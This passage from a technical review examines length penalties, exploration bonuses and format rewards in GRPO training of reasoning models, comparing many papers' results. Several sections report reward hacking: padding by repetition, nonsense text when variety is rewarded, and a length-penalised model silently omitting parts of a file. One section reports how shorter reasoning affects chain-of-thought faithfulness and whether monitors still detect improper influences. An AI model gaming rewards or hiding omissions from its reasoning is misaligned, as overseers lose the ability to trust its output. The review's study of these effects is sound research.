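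At $\beta=0$, there is also some pressure to shorten wrong answers. A rollout that hits the token limit has no boxed answer, so it loses the format reward. When every answer in a group is wrong but only some rollouts finish, the finished ones get a positive advantage. This pressure stops once the answers fit within the limit.

A correct-only penalty can also give a correct answer a negative advantage, so that the update makes it less likely. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example in which a group has three correct and three wrong answers, and a penalty cuts the correct rewards from 1 each to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The advantage of the longest correct answer drops from 1 to −0.17. This penalty is much harsher than the one in the sweep, where a correct answer never scores below 1 before the format reward. In the sweep, a correct answer can get a negative advantage only if at least 13 of the 16 answers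 are correct.

The tallies also have problems. Lee and colleagues report that all 8 runs with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed, as did 1 of the 6 runs without one. That makes 14 runs, but they describe 11 configurations, give compute figures for 11 and print formulas for 9. They list GRPO-LEAD among the methods that penalise wrong answers by length, so the 8 presumably include it, but its formula gives every wrong answer the same score.

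The published figures also don't show that every collapsed run met the criterion. The criterion refers to reasoning tokens, but the table lists total tokens, which never fall below 561. The run at $\beta=0.10$ would have met the criterion only if it had produced more than 950 tokens outside its reasoning.

A fixed brevity reward under GRPO can reduce a small model's accuracy from 88% to about 60% within a few hundred steps, and limiting the reward to correct answers doesn't reliably prevent this. It has not yet been proven that length terms on wrong answers are the cause.

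### The adaptive reward

Lee and colleagues propose a reward called ACOER (Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward) as the repair. Wrong answers get no length term, and a correct answer scores

$$r=1+\alpha_t\,\frac{\log\big(1+5(1-\ell/B_t)\big)}{\log 6}$$

The budget $B_t$ is 85% of the running average length of correct answers, so it shrinks as the model gets more concise, down to a minimum of 512 tokens. The weight $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.02. After a 200-step warm-up, each adjustment raises it by 2% while accuracy holds, or lowers it by 5% if accuracy has fallen by more than 0.02 over the last 100 steps. The weight stays between 0.01 and 0.50.

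Because of the logarithm, the same cut in length earns less reward when the answer is already short. Shortening an answer by a tenth of its budget adds $0.23\,\alpha_t$ if the answer uses the whole budget, but only $0.05\,\alpha_t$ if it uses a fifth of it.

| Model | MATH-500 | MATH-Hard | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8%, 5,553 | 76.4%, 7,958 | 30.0%, 13,298 | 55.3%, 9,579 |
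| Correctness only | 88.8%, 4,091 | 77.6%, 6,277 | 33.3%, 11,836 | 56.2%, 7,982 |
| Fixed bonus (β = 0), surviving seed | 84.4%, 2,255 | 70.9%, 4,149 | 10.0%, 8,191 | 33.2%, 4,767 |
| ACOER | 88.4%, 2,134 | 78.1%, 3,509 | 36.7%, 8,922 | 55.3%, 5,177 |

ACOER cut token use on MATH-500 by 62% with almost no loss of accuracy. Lee and colleagues report that its small gains in accuracy over correctness-only training aren't statistically significant, so its benefit is lower token use.

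It did lose accuracy on Level 5 of MATH-500, the hardest level, where the score fell from 78.4% to 74.6% while responses shrank from 8,404 to 3,986 tokens. On the easiest level, responses shrank from 2,814 to 603 tokens with no loss. The Level 5 drop may well be due to chance rather than to the shorter responses, because it amounts to five problems out of 134, and the score rose by 1.7 points on MATH-Hard, which has 1,324 problems of the same level from the same source.

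The printed formula can't be exactly what the code computed, because the logarithm is undefined for answers longer than 1.2 times the budget (1.02 times the running average), and many correct answers must be longer than that. The code presumably caps the length somewhere, and anyone copying the reward has to choose a cap. The main text also adds the format reward only to wrong answers, which would give a correctly formatted wrong answer the same score as a correct answer that uses its whole budget. The appendix adds it to every answer, which makes more sense.

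It is also unclear which part of ACOER prevents the collapse. If the weight grows at every step, it reaches its ceiling of 0.50 within about 163 steps, which is above the fixed bonus of 0.3. The weight cancels in all-correct groups, so lowering it when accuracy drops has no effect on them. The flattening curve is a more likely explanation. But the results come from a single ACOER run, and one of the two runs with the fixed bonus also avoided collapse on MATH-500.

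Stopping the ReCut run early would have kept much of the gain. At step 400, before it collapsed, it scored 87.6% on MATH-500 with 2,487 tokens, close to what ACOER reached after three times as much training. By then it had lost 2.8 points on MATH-Hard and almost nothing on OlympiadBench. A developer who saves checkpoints and tests them on hard problems can pick a good one from a run that later collapses.

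### Other experiments with length terms on wrong answers

Length terms on wrong answers do not reliably cause collapse. In *Step-GRPO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen3-1.7B with the length term from Kimi k1.5, which penalises long wrong answers. Its answers on MATH-500 shortened from 5,777 tokens to 2,718, while its accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 89.4%. But across six benchmarks the model averaged 60.7%, against 66.1% after training on correctness alone, and on AIME 2025 it solved 20% of the problems instead of 40%.

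Their run differed from Lee and colleagues' in using groups of 5, a batch size of 512, a lower learning rate and a penalty for drifting from the original model. Any of these could have kept the run stable.

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*. They trained a 1.5B reasoning model for 100 steps on groups of 12 rollouts. Each group had three complete answers and nine more made by cutting those three off at 25%, 50% and 75% of their length and making the model answer immediately. They compared a length reward applied only to correct answers with one applied to all answers.

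| Length reward | Mean tokens | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4,765 | 58.9% |
| None | 3,974 | 62.4% |
| Correct answers only | 2,710 | 63.3% |
| All answers | 4,658 | 60.2% |

Rewarding short wrong answers made the model's responses longer than they were with no length reward. Han and colleagues explain that a short wrong answer and a long correct one then earn similar rewards, which blurs the incentive to shorten correct answers. Their numbers support the claim that the rewards are similar. The length reward can reach 1.19 and correctness is worth only 0.9, so if the same formula applies to wrong answers, a short wrong answer can score 1.29 and a long correct one 1.05. But a reward that ranks answers this way should produce short wrong answers, and the model wrote long ones.

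In two other runs of the same experiment, raising the weight on correctness from 0.9 to 1.5 gave responses of 4,547 tokens, and raising the weight on length from 1.0 to 1.5 (with correctness at 1.0) gave 4,482, although a stronger reward for brevity should have shortened them. Because both changes gave about 4,500 tokens, the response length when all answers receive the length reward may be due more to the fragility of the chosen setting than to rewarding wrong answers. The results of this experiment and the sweep both favour applying length rewards only to correct answers, but applying them to all answers failed in opposite ways.

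Responses can also shrink to almost nothing even without a length penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO reduced the responses of an audio question-answering model to near-zero length. The full method, which also scored the reasoning steps and penalised length, kept response length steady. When the length penalty was removed from the full method, response length grew without limit. Rewarding only the final answer may be enough to eliminate written reasoning if the task rarely requires it to reach the right answer.

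### How much of the damage comes from the optimiser

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that developers blame the length penalty for problems that the training algorithm causes. They used the simplest length penalty available, which gives zero to any response over 4,000 tokens and 1 to a shorter response if it is correct. Under standard GRPO, this penalty shortened DeepSeek-R1-7B's responses, but the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. They then changed three things about the training and kept the penalty the same.

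They first normalised advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's. Accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3% higher than with GRPO at a similar length. They also raised the upper clipping limit. Only about 1% of tokens are clipped, but many of these are words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that start a new line of reasoning. With the higher limit, the model's choice of words stayed varied.

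Last, Liu and colleagues used DAPO's filter to remove prompts on which all 16 rollouts scored zero or all 16 were correct. At the start of training, all 16 scored zero on nearly half the prompts, mostly because they ran over the length limit. Later, all 16 were correct on nearly 40% of prompts. With the filter, responses shortened quickly and then grew back towards the limit, whereas without it they settled at about 2,000 tokens, half of what the penalty allowed.

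The filter probably helps by filling each update with groups whose rewards differ, which nearly doubles the number of such groups early in training. Liu and colleagues think the easy prompts had taught the model to be too brief, but that can't be quite right, because a group with 16 equal rewards has no effect on the model.

With all three changes, the 7B model's average response fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and its accuracy rose slightly on all five benchmarks. The 1.5B model's average response fell from 10,499 tokens to 2,466, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 29.8% to 34.4%. Liu and colleagues then tried more elaborate penalties with the same training recipe. These gave the same trade-off between accuracy and length, and none clearly beat the simple cutoff. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on correctness alone, so ordinary reinforcement learning may account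 for part of the gain in accuracy.

Chen and colleagues provide some outside evidence that a length cutoff can reduce accuracy under standard GRPO. When they trained Qwen3-8B with a hard cutoff at 8,192 tokens, its average accuracy fell from 79.9% to 75.5%. GRPO without the tighter cutoff raised it to 80.9%.

The recipe didn't preserve accuracy on every model. On a stronger 8B model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano, it cut responses from 5,996 to 2,735 tokens but lowered AIME 2024 accuracy from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues attributed the drop to public training data being too easy for the model. They recovered the lost accuracy without more training by taking the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaling them by 0.7 and adding them to the original model. This brought accuracy back to 66.7%, with responses of 3,237 tokens.

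Liu and colleagues used 512 prompts per update. The settings that Lee and colleagues list for the sweep allow at most 8 per GPU, so a few all-correct groups could dominate an update. The penalties also differ, because a cutoff gives no reward for shortening an answer from 2,000 tokens to 1,000, while the sweep's bonus keeps rewarding shorter answers down to zero tokens. Rerunning the sweep with large batches would show which difference matters more.

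### The same penalty on an early and a late checkpoint

Whether a length penalty helps can also depend on when it begins. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows this on a toy task, in which a small transformer computes the parity of 15 bits. Each bit is +1 or −1, and the parity is their product. In the training data, 10% of the examples multiply the bits one at a time, 10% skip every other step, and 80% give only the answer. The model learns the worked examples but can't learn to compute the parity in one step, so when it gives only the answer, it is right about half the time.

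They then trained the model by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]-0.4\,\frac{|y|}{15}$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response. Starting from a checkpoint after 50,000 steps of ordinary training, the model became both accurate and brief. From a checkpoint after 5,000 steps, the same penalty made the training fail, although without a penalty the early checkpoint had learned the task. Tsilivis and colleagues explain that the early model hadn't yet learned the medium-length solutions.

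If we ignore the end marker, the reward is 0.60 for a correct full solution, 0.79 for a correct medium one, and 0.47 on average for a coin flip. The late model can increase its reward by switching to the medium solution. The early model can only produce the full solution, which, when correct, beats guessing by 0.13, compared with 0.50 when there is no penalty. If its full solutions are correct less than 87% of the time, guessing has a higher average reward.

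GRPO didn't cause this failure, because Tsilivis and colleagues used REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Theirs is a toy result, but it suggests a quick test before adding a length penalty, which is to sample from the model and see whether it can already solve the problems in roughly the length the penalty targets. The result doesn't explain why the sweep and DLER came out differently, since both began with models that already reasoned well.

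### Side effects on stated reasoning, shortcuts and refusals

Developers read a model's reasoning to see what its answers depend on, so they need to know whether shorter reasoning is less informative. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 4B to 8B parameters in five ways each, for 15 combinations: with a hard length cutoff, with the length penalty from Kimi k1.5, and with target lengths in the prompt at three different budgets.

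They measured faithfulness by how well the reasoning lets other models predict the trained model's behaviour. A predictor sees one question and the model's answer, and guesses how the model will answer a similar question. It does this first without the reasoning and then with it. If its accuracy goes from $a_{\text{no}}$ to $a_{\text{cot}}$, the faithfulness score is

$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}}-a_{\text{no}}}{1-a_{\text{no}}}$$

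so a rise from 70% to 80% gives 33%. The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. For the 7B model Olmo3, training with target lengths cut the reasoning by about 70% and the score from 38.4% to around 21%.

Most of the loss in faithfulness came from inconsistent answers rather than shorter reasoning. The trained models answered the same question differently from one sample to the next, and an explanation can't reliably predict answers that vary at random. Olmo3 originally decided whether a patient had diabetes almost entirely by glucose level, and repeated samples gave its usual answer 99.4% of the time. After training with a 1,000-token target, that fell to 83.5% and its faithfulness score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%, though it still named glucose as the main risk in its reasoning. Across all 15 combinations, the change in faithfulness had a correlation of 0.87 with the change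 in consistency and only 0.46 with the change in length. The Kimi penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% without reducing faithfulness, and the model's score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a monitor that reads only the reasoning can detect when something improper has influenced the answer, such as the user's political views or a remark that most colleagues favour a certain diagnosis. It mostly still could, except when the reasoning had been shortened very heavily. One sentence is enough to disclose an influence, so a length penalty has less to remove.

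Earlier tests of this kind gave conflicting results on whether a length penalty makes a model's reasoning more or less faithful. The tester adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, for example that a Stanford professor prefers a certain option, and checks the reasoning whenever the model switches to that option. Arora and Zanette searched for words such as "Stanford" and "professor" and found that a length penalty made models less faithful. But a model can mention the professor and then claim to have decided independently. If the tester instead counts how often the reasoning gives the hint as grounds for the answer, that rate goes up with the length penalty, on Arora and Zanette's own models as well as on Qwen3-4B and an 8B Nemotron model. Shorter responses explain only part of the rise, because it also appears among responses of equal length. The position of the hint in the prompt also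 changes the results, so a faithfulness score for a length-trained model is hard to interpret without the details of the test.

A length penalty can lead a model to take shortcuts on other tasks. After Qwen3-4B was trained on mathematics with a length penalty on correct answers, its success rate at counting the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text fell from 94% to 84%. In half of the failures, it had checked the text paragraph by paragraph instead of word by word, and prompting it to work step by step restored the word-by-word check. A more heavily penalised version was asked to move one method out of a Python class and return the whole file. It often stopped copying partway and left out later methods that needed no change, but it kept copying if a later method did need a change. Nothing in its reasoning indicated that it was going to leave anything out.

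After the same kind of training, three small models gave more flat refusals and fewer refusals with an explanation when tested on 2,500 requests for help with fraud or deception. The share of requests they complied with barely changed.

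## Rewards for length and exploration, and how they clash with brevity

Responses can grow longer even when no reward term explicitly rewards length. Developers first saw this with learned reward models, which they train on pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Raters often pick the longer answer, so the reward model learns to score length along with quality, and a policy trained on its scores learns to pad its answers. In *ODIN* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues gave the reward model two outputs. They trained one to correlate with length and the other not to, then used only the second for reinforcement learning. This removed almost all of the correlation between reward and length.

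A learned reward model can therefore contain a length term that nobody wrote. If a developer then adds a brevity penalty, the two terms oppose each other, and the weight of the learned one is unknown. It's cleaner to remove length from the learned score first, as ODIN does, although the resulting score may undervalue long answers to questions that need them.

### Paying wrong answers to be longer

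Some developers reward length on purpose. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, wanted a model to try and check more ideas within one response before settling on an answer. Their method, Length-Incentivized Exploration, gives correct answers no length term and gives wrong ones

$$r_{\text{len}}=-\eta\,\max(0,\ \ell_{\text{ref}}+\Delta-\ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the response, $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ the length of the untrained model's response to the same problem, and $\Delta$ the extra length required. With $\eta$ at 0.3/9,000, a wrong answer that falls 1,000 tokens short of its target loses 0.033. One that reaches the target loses nothing, so a wrong answer never outranks a correct one.

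When every answer in a group is wrong, the length reward's weight cancels, just as a length penalty's does. With a target of 6,000 tokens, wrong answers of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens get advantages of −1.26, −0.63, +0.63 and +1.26. A linear length penalty gives them the same values with opposite signs. The pressure to write longer answers stops once they all reach the target.

Wang and colleagues mainly used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes advantages the same way but clips whole responses instead of single tokens. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

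| Model and algorithm | Without the method | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, GSPO | 30.6% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, GSPO | 49.4% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, GSPO | 56.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO | 43.6% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 49.9% | 52.6% |

The gains hold across models but not on every benchmark. With plain GRPO, for example, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 18.7% to 16.4%. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, the 4B model trained with GSPO rose from 66.1% to 67.6%. A second round of training with a 12,000-token limit instead of 8,192 raised its mathematics average to 56.3%, but Wang and colleagues don't report plain GSPO at that limit, so the higher limit or the extra training could explain the increase.

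Their theoretical argument is weaker than their results. They argue that exploring widely takes long responses and that models almost never sample these. If the chance of stopping is at least $\epsilon$ at every token, the model produces a response of length $\ell$ with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^{\ell-1}$. The bound holds, but $\epsilon$ has to be the smallest chance of stopping at any token, and that chance can be tiny in the middle of a calculation. If it is one in a hundred million, the bound for 8,000 tokens is about 0.9999, so it barely limits how often the model could produce responses that long.

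A gentler term only stops wrong answers from being too short. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, trained a 3B model to answer questions about images and found that its answers became shorter and often incomplete, although the reward didn't favour brevity. They compared each wrong answer with the shortest correct answer in its group, of length $\ell_{\min}$, and added

$$r_{\text{short}}=-\min\big(P_{\max},\ \max(0,\ \ell_{\min}-\ell)\big)$$

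where $P_{\max}$ caps the penalty. With this term, response length held steady. A wrong answer gains nothing by growing beyond $\ell_{\min}$, so the term gives the model little reason to pad. But the formula needs a correct answer to compare with, and a group in which every answer is wrong has none.

The penalty can also reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose a group of eight has one correct answer with a reward of 1, six short wrong answers at −0.5 each and one long wrong answer at 0. The mean is −0.25. Gulhane and Indurthi only subtract the mean, so the long wrong answer has an advantage of +0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation as well would raise it to +0.5.

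### Padding and the penalties against it

The easiest way to make a response longer is to repeat something. When Wang and colleagues trained with their length term alone, responses became extremely long and the share of distinct ten-token phrases in them fell sharply. Requiring 8,000 extra tokens from the start caused repetition loops and damaged the model's reasoning. With increments of 100 or 500 tokens, length and accuracy both grew steadily.

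A fixed penalty applies to responses in which ten-token phrases recur more than ten times, to prevent padding. Its weight is 0.6, though the printed formulas apply the weight twice, which would make the penalty 0.36. The penalty alone kept the text varied but short. Combining it with the length term gave the highest accuracy of any variant.

A threshold of six repetitions penalizes some of the variable names and connecting words that mathematical writing naturally repeats, while a threshold of 15 allows more padding. In the GRPO runs with the higher clipping limit, thresholds of six and 15 both averaged 51.5%, compared with 52.7% for a threshold of ten and 49.9% with no length or repetition term. The difference of about one point between thresholds is too small to show exactly where the threshold should be.

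Some of the added length was probably useful. Wang and colleagues used another language model to label the reasoning in the responses, which gave 121 cases of backtracking with their method and 103 without. They also used it to map the reasoning in 40 responses to AIME problems, where the average depth rose from 13.8 steps to 14.75. Padding alone wouldn't produce these increases, though they are modest.

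Rewarding variety directly worked worse than penalising repetition. When Wang and colleagues used the number of distinct phrases as a reward, the count rose sharply, but then the model began writing random characters and irrelevant LaTeX symbols, and its accuracy dropped. *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure in earlier work, where a model rewarded for using words typical of reasoning repeated them without reasoning. A developer who rewards length or variety should therefore check samples for nonsense as well as repetition.

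### Entropy, curiosity and novelty

The standard exploration bonus uses *entropy*, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the next token:

$$H_t=-\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. An entropy bonus with weight $\beta$ adds $\beta\sum_t H_t$ to the training objective to keep the probabilities more spread out than they would be with the task reward alone.

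Cheng and colleagues instead add each token's entropy to its advantage but treat it as a constant, so the update doesn't directly optimize entropy. This gives extra reinforcement to tokens chosen when the model was uncertain, which are often words such as "however" or the start of a check. Because the update makes those tokens more likely, the model becomes more certain. After 2,000 steps, its entropy was 0.17, against 0.34 without the bonus. Responses became longer but no more repetitive. With GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 55.3% to 58.5% on MATH-500 and from 10.7% to 11.8% on AIME 2025. An ordinary entropy bonus did worse than this method on three of the four benchmarks but better on AIME 2024, where it scored 16.0% against 12.6%.

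A curiosity bonus rewards the model for surprising itself. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, measure surprise by the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a response, which is the logarithm of its perplexity:

$$B=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(o_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $\pi(o_t)$ is the probability the model gave to the token it chose. The surprise is 0.11 if the model chooses a token with a probability of 90%, and 4.6 if the probability is 1%. Entropy doesn't depend on which token the model picks, so it would be the same in both cases. With a curiosity bonus, a confident mistake scores lower than a hesitant one. Under plain GRPO, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, but with the bonus it remained less confident when wrong.

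When applied temporarily, the bonus raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2% with GRPO alone to 50.6%. Keeping it at full strength throughout training left accuracy at 48.2%. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early in training and then removed it abruptly.

Count-based bonuses reward situations that the model has rarely visited. They are difficult to use with language because a model almost never writes the same long response twice. Dai and colleagues tried to group similar responses by converting each one into a short code, but most responses got the same code or neighbouring ones, so the counts were useless.

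*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates the counts with a second network and random coin flips. Each visit to a context produces a new random list of +1s and −1s, which the network is trained to predict. Because the flips are random, the best prediction is the average of the lists already drawn for that context. After one visit, each entry in the average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. After $n$ visits, the flips have partly cancelled and the expected square is $1/n$. A large prediction therefore means that the context is rare. Similar contexts share their counts because the network makes similar predictions for them.

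With this bonus, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.5% to 42.2% under GRPO and from 42.2% to 44.9% under DAPO. Zhang and colleagues also had to counter reward hacking, so they count only the most novel tokens in each response, ignore isolated ones, and remove the bonus for pointless repetition, unneeded code and rare characters.

A novelty bonus can also reward length unintentionally. If each token gets a bonus of 1 and the bonuses are summed, a response of 8,000 tokens gets 8,000. Zhang and colleagues instead add the variances and take the square root, which gives about 89. Their final formula also divides by the response's length before taking the root, so a response gets no more just for being long. They report that the resulting reasoning was shorter and more focused. Dai and colleagues' bonus is also an average, so neither bonus has to conflict with brevity.

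### How an entropy bonus can lead to random text

An entropy bonus is harder to control in long responses. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to response length in tokens and vocabulary size, which multiply each other's effect.

The total entropy of a response grows with its length. If entropy averages 0.3 per token, a 500-token response totals 150 and an 8,000-token response totals 2,400. With $\beta$ at 0.005, these totals add 0.75 and 12 to the objective, while a correct answer adds 1.

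The usual code for an entropy bonus raises the entropy at each position in text the model has already written, so it doesn't directly reward longer responses, as adding the total entropy to the reward would. But the bonus's effect still grows with length relative to the effect of the correctness reward. Correctness gives one score to the whole response, and its effects on tokens that don't change the answer mostly cancel out over many samples, while the entropy bonus pushes every position toward higher entropy. Averaging over tokens doesn't fix this imbalance, because it divides both effects by the same length.

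To raise entropy, the update has to move probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones, and nearly all of the vocabulary is unlikely. Qwen2.5-7B has 152,064 tokens, but at a typical position fewer than five have a probability above one in a million, and most of the others would make no sense there.

Even a little probability on unsuitable tokens can ruin a long response. If these tokens have a combined probability of 0.0001 at each position, a 200-token response has a 98% chance of containing none, but an 8,000-token response has only a 45% chance. At 0.001, the chances are 82% and 0.03%. Once the model samples an unsuitable token, it has to continue from it.

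Hu and colleagues measure the pressure by adding up $|1+\log p|$ over all the unlikely tokens, which gives enormous totals. This exaggerates the effect, and they note that the real update also depends on how the model computes its probabilities. The network produces a score $z_v$ for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. The effect of the bonus on a score is proportional to

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_v}=-p_v(\log p_v+H)$$

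The factor $p_v$ makes the push on a very unlikely token tiny, but the push grows as the token becomes more likely, so the process can accelerate. This may be why entropy shot up after about 1,500 steps when Cheng and colleagues tried an ordinary entropy bonus. In Hu and colleagues' run with a weight of 0.05, the policy degraded to a uniform distribution, which produces random text.

Their most direct test changed which tokens the bonus applied to. They trained a 7B reasoning model with responses of up to 8,192 tokens and tested it on AIME 2024.

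| Entropy bonus | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.92% |
| Over the full vocabulary | 53.23% |
| Over likely tokens only | 58.13% |

The result supports the idea that unlikely tokens cause the damage, but the bonus hardly helped even after Hu and colleagues removed those tokens. The evidence is thin, since the benchmark has only 30 problems. The paper describes the scores as averages of eight attempts at each problem, but two of them can't be, because such averages move in steps of 0.42 points. The experiment also didn't vary response length under an entropy bonus, so the claim that the problem gets worse with length is still untested.

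Hu and colleagues' replacement encourages variety between whole responses instead of between individual tokens. For half of the 16 rollouts, they append a random number from 1 to 10 to the prompt and train the model to be more certain given that number. For the other half, a weaker bonus keeps entropy up. They want different numbers to lead to different solutions, each written confidently. On four models, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 1.7 to 4.2 points higher than with GRPO. But the term that lowers entropy has twice the weight of the one that raises it, and they didn't test using the same number every time, so some of the gain may come from greater certainty.

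### Why brevity wins on unsolved problems

A brevity term and a term that encourages longer reasoning can balance each other. The clearest example is the model in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, whose responses shrank to almost nothing under plain GRPO and grew without limit under the new reward when it had no length penalty. The full reward is

$$R=R_{\text{outcome}}+\gamma R_{\text{rubric}}+\delta\Big(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\Big)$$

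where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ covers correctness and format, $L$ is a reference length, and $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are weights. For $R_{\text{rubric}}$, a judge model checks the reasoning against a list of criteria whose weights add up to 1. Writing more can satisfy more criteria. When every rollout in a group meets a criterion, the training program drops it, and the judge proposes new ones based on what the better rollouts did. The model therefore always has another criterion to write for, which probably explains why length kept growing without the penalty.

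With the penalty, satisfying a criterion of weight $w$ raises the reward only if it takes fewer than $\gamma wL/\delta$ extra tokens. If $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are equal and $L$ is 1,000, a criterion with a weight of 0.2 justifies fewer than 200 extra tokens. The balance works because the rubric gives better wrong answers higher scores. A correctness reward gives all wrong answers the same score, so it can't offset a brevity term on unsolved problems.

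Suppose the model can solve a problem only by writing at least 6,000 tokens. It writes that much in 10% of its attempts, and 5% of those long attempts succeed. A group of 16 attempts then has a 7.7% chance of containing a correct answer. In the other 92.3% of groups, every answer is wrong, and a length penalty on all answers makes long attempts less likely. If their share falls to 2%, that chance falls to 1.6%. The penalty can therefore remove long attempts before the model has a correct one to learn from.

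Adding a reward for length doesn't reliably solve this. For example, a penalty of 0.3 per 8,000 tokens on every answer nearly cancels Wang and colleagues' term, which gives wrong answers back 0.3 per 9,000 tokens up to their target. Wrong answers are left with a net penalty of 0.004 per 1,000 tokens. In an all-wrong group, this remainder is the only difference between the rewards, so its small size doesn't matter. For answers of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, the shortest again gets +1.26 and the longest −1.26, as if the length reward weren't there. Changing 9,000 to 7,000 reverses every sign. The two terms conflict less if the brevity penalty applies only to correct answers, since Wang and colleagues' term applies only to wrong ones.

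### Whether limits on the bonus prevent a reversal

Developers often cap an exploration bonus so that it can't turn a penalty for a wrong answer into a reward. Dai and colleagues score correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1, and cap the bonus at a third of the score's absolute value. A wrong answer therefore gets a total reward between −1 and −0.67. As they conclude, the bonus can't reverse the sign of the reward, but the cap doesn't prevent it from reversing the sign of the advantage.

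If four wrong answers, each scored −1, get bonuses of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25, their rewards are −0.95, −0.90, −0.80 and −0.75, and their advantages are −1.26, −0.63, +0.63 and +1.26. The update therefore makes the two most surprising wrong answers more likely. The cap works much better in a group that also contains correct answers, where a wrong answer can get a positive advantage only if less than a sixth of the group is correct. If wrong answers scored 0 instead of −1, the cap of a third of their score would also be 0, and they would get no bonus.

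Cheng and colleagues cap their exploration bonus at half of the advantage's absolute value, so an advantage of −1 can rise only to −0.5 and can't change sign. Zhang and colleagues also limit their bonus to a fixed fraction of the advantage. If correctness is the only other reward term, however, every advantage is zero in a group whose answers are all wrong, and so is the bonus. Both caps then remove the reward for exploration on problems that the model can't yet solve.

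A length penalty on all answers restores Cheng and colleagues' bonus, but the bonus can then further reinforce short wrong answers. In the earlier example, it can raise the shortest wrong answer's advantage from +1.26 to +1.90, and the longest's only from −1.26 to −0.63. The cap keeps the bonus from changing the sign of an advantage, so the brevity term still determines which wrong answers are reinforced.

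| Bonus | Limit | Effect when all answers are wrong | Effect after adding a length penalty on all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise (Dai and colleagues) | A third of the reward | Favours the more surprising answers | The term that varies more has more influence |
| Token entropy (Cheng and colleagues) | Half of the advantage | None | Short answers still go up and long ones down |
| Novelty (Zhang and colleagues) | A fixed fraction of the advantage | None | Short answers still go up and long ones down |
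| Length (Wang and colleagues) | Stops at the target | Favours longer answers | The steeper term wins below the target |

Reversing the sign is sometimes reasonable, because on a problem that the model has never solved, every rollout is wrong, and a bonus can encourage a new approach only by making some wrong answers more likely. But the bonus may favour strange or padded answers over promising ones. Discarding all-wrong groups, as DAPO does, avoids that risk and the pressure towards short wrong answers, but it also removes the groups in which Wang and colleagues' length term has the most influence.

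## Format rewards that are learned first and hide failure

A model usually learns the required format long before it gets better at the task. The same format rule applies to every prompt, so what the model learns about format on one problem helps on all the others. Most models also follow the format some of the time before training starts, so the algorithm can compare responses that follow it with responses that don't. If 44% of a model's responses have the right tags, about 99% of groups of eight contain both tagged and untagged responses. If the model solves a hard problem 5% of the time, only about 34% of groups of eight contain a correct answer.

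In most published curves, the model learns the format first. In *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025), format compliance rose quickly to nearly its maximum, while accuracy kept improving until close to the end of training. Exceptions include the tool-calling run plotted in *SAW* and a run in which format compliance ended at 0% after a change of normalisation.

### Rising rewards without rising accuracy

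Developers often watch the total reward, which can rise from early format learning and make the model seem to be improving at the task. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) uses a reward for grade-school mathematics that gives 2.0 points for a correct answer and up to 1.7 for features a wrong answer can also have, such as the expected tags and a number in the answer. A model that solves 30% of the problems and earns none of the 1.7 points has a mean reward of 0.6. If it then learned the format perfectly but stopped solving any problems, its mean reward would rise to 1.7.

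Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, measured this effect in a 0.8B model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. They compared three rewards:

- 1 for an exact match with the reference answer, and 0 otherwise
- partial credit for words shared with the reference answer
- the same partial credit, but with 0.1 for a well-formed answer that shares no words with the reference

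At the first measurement, the model gave exact answers 4.5–4.8% of the time under all three rewards, but the mean rewards were 0.045, 0.072 and 0.113. Jayadas and colleagues attribute the 2.5-fold difference between the first and third to formatting alone. Formatting can't explain all of it, because the second reward has no format term and its mean is already 0.027 above the first. The 0.1 for well-formed answers explains the other 0.041, about 60% of the gap.

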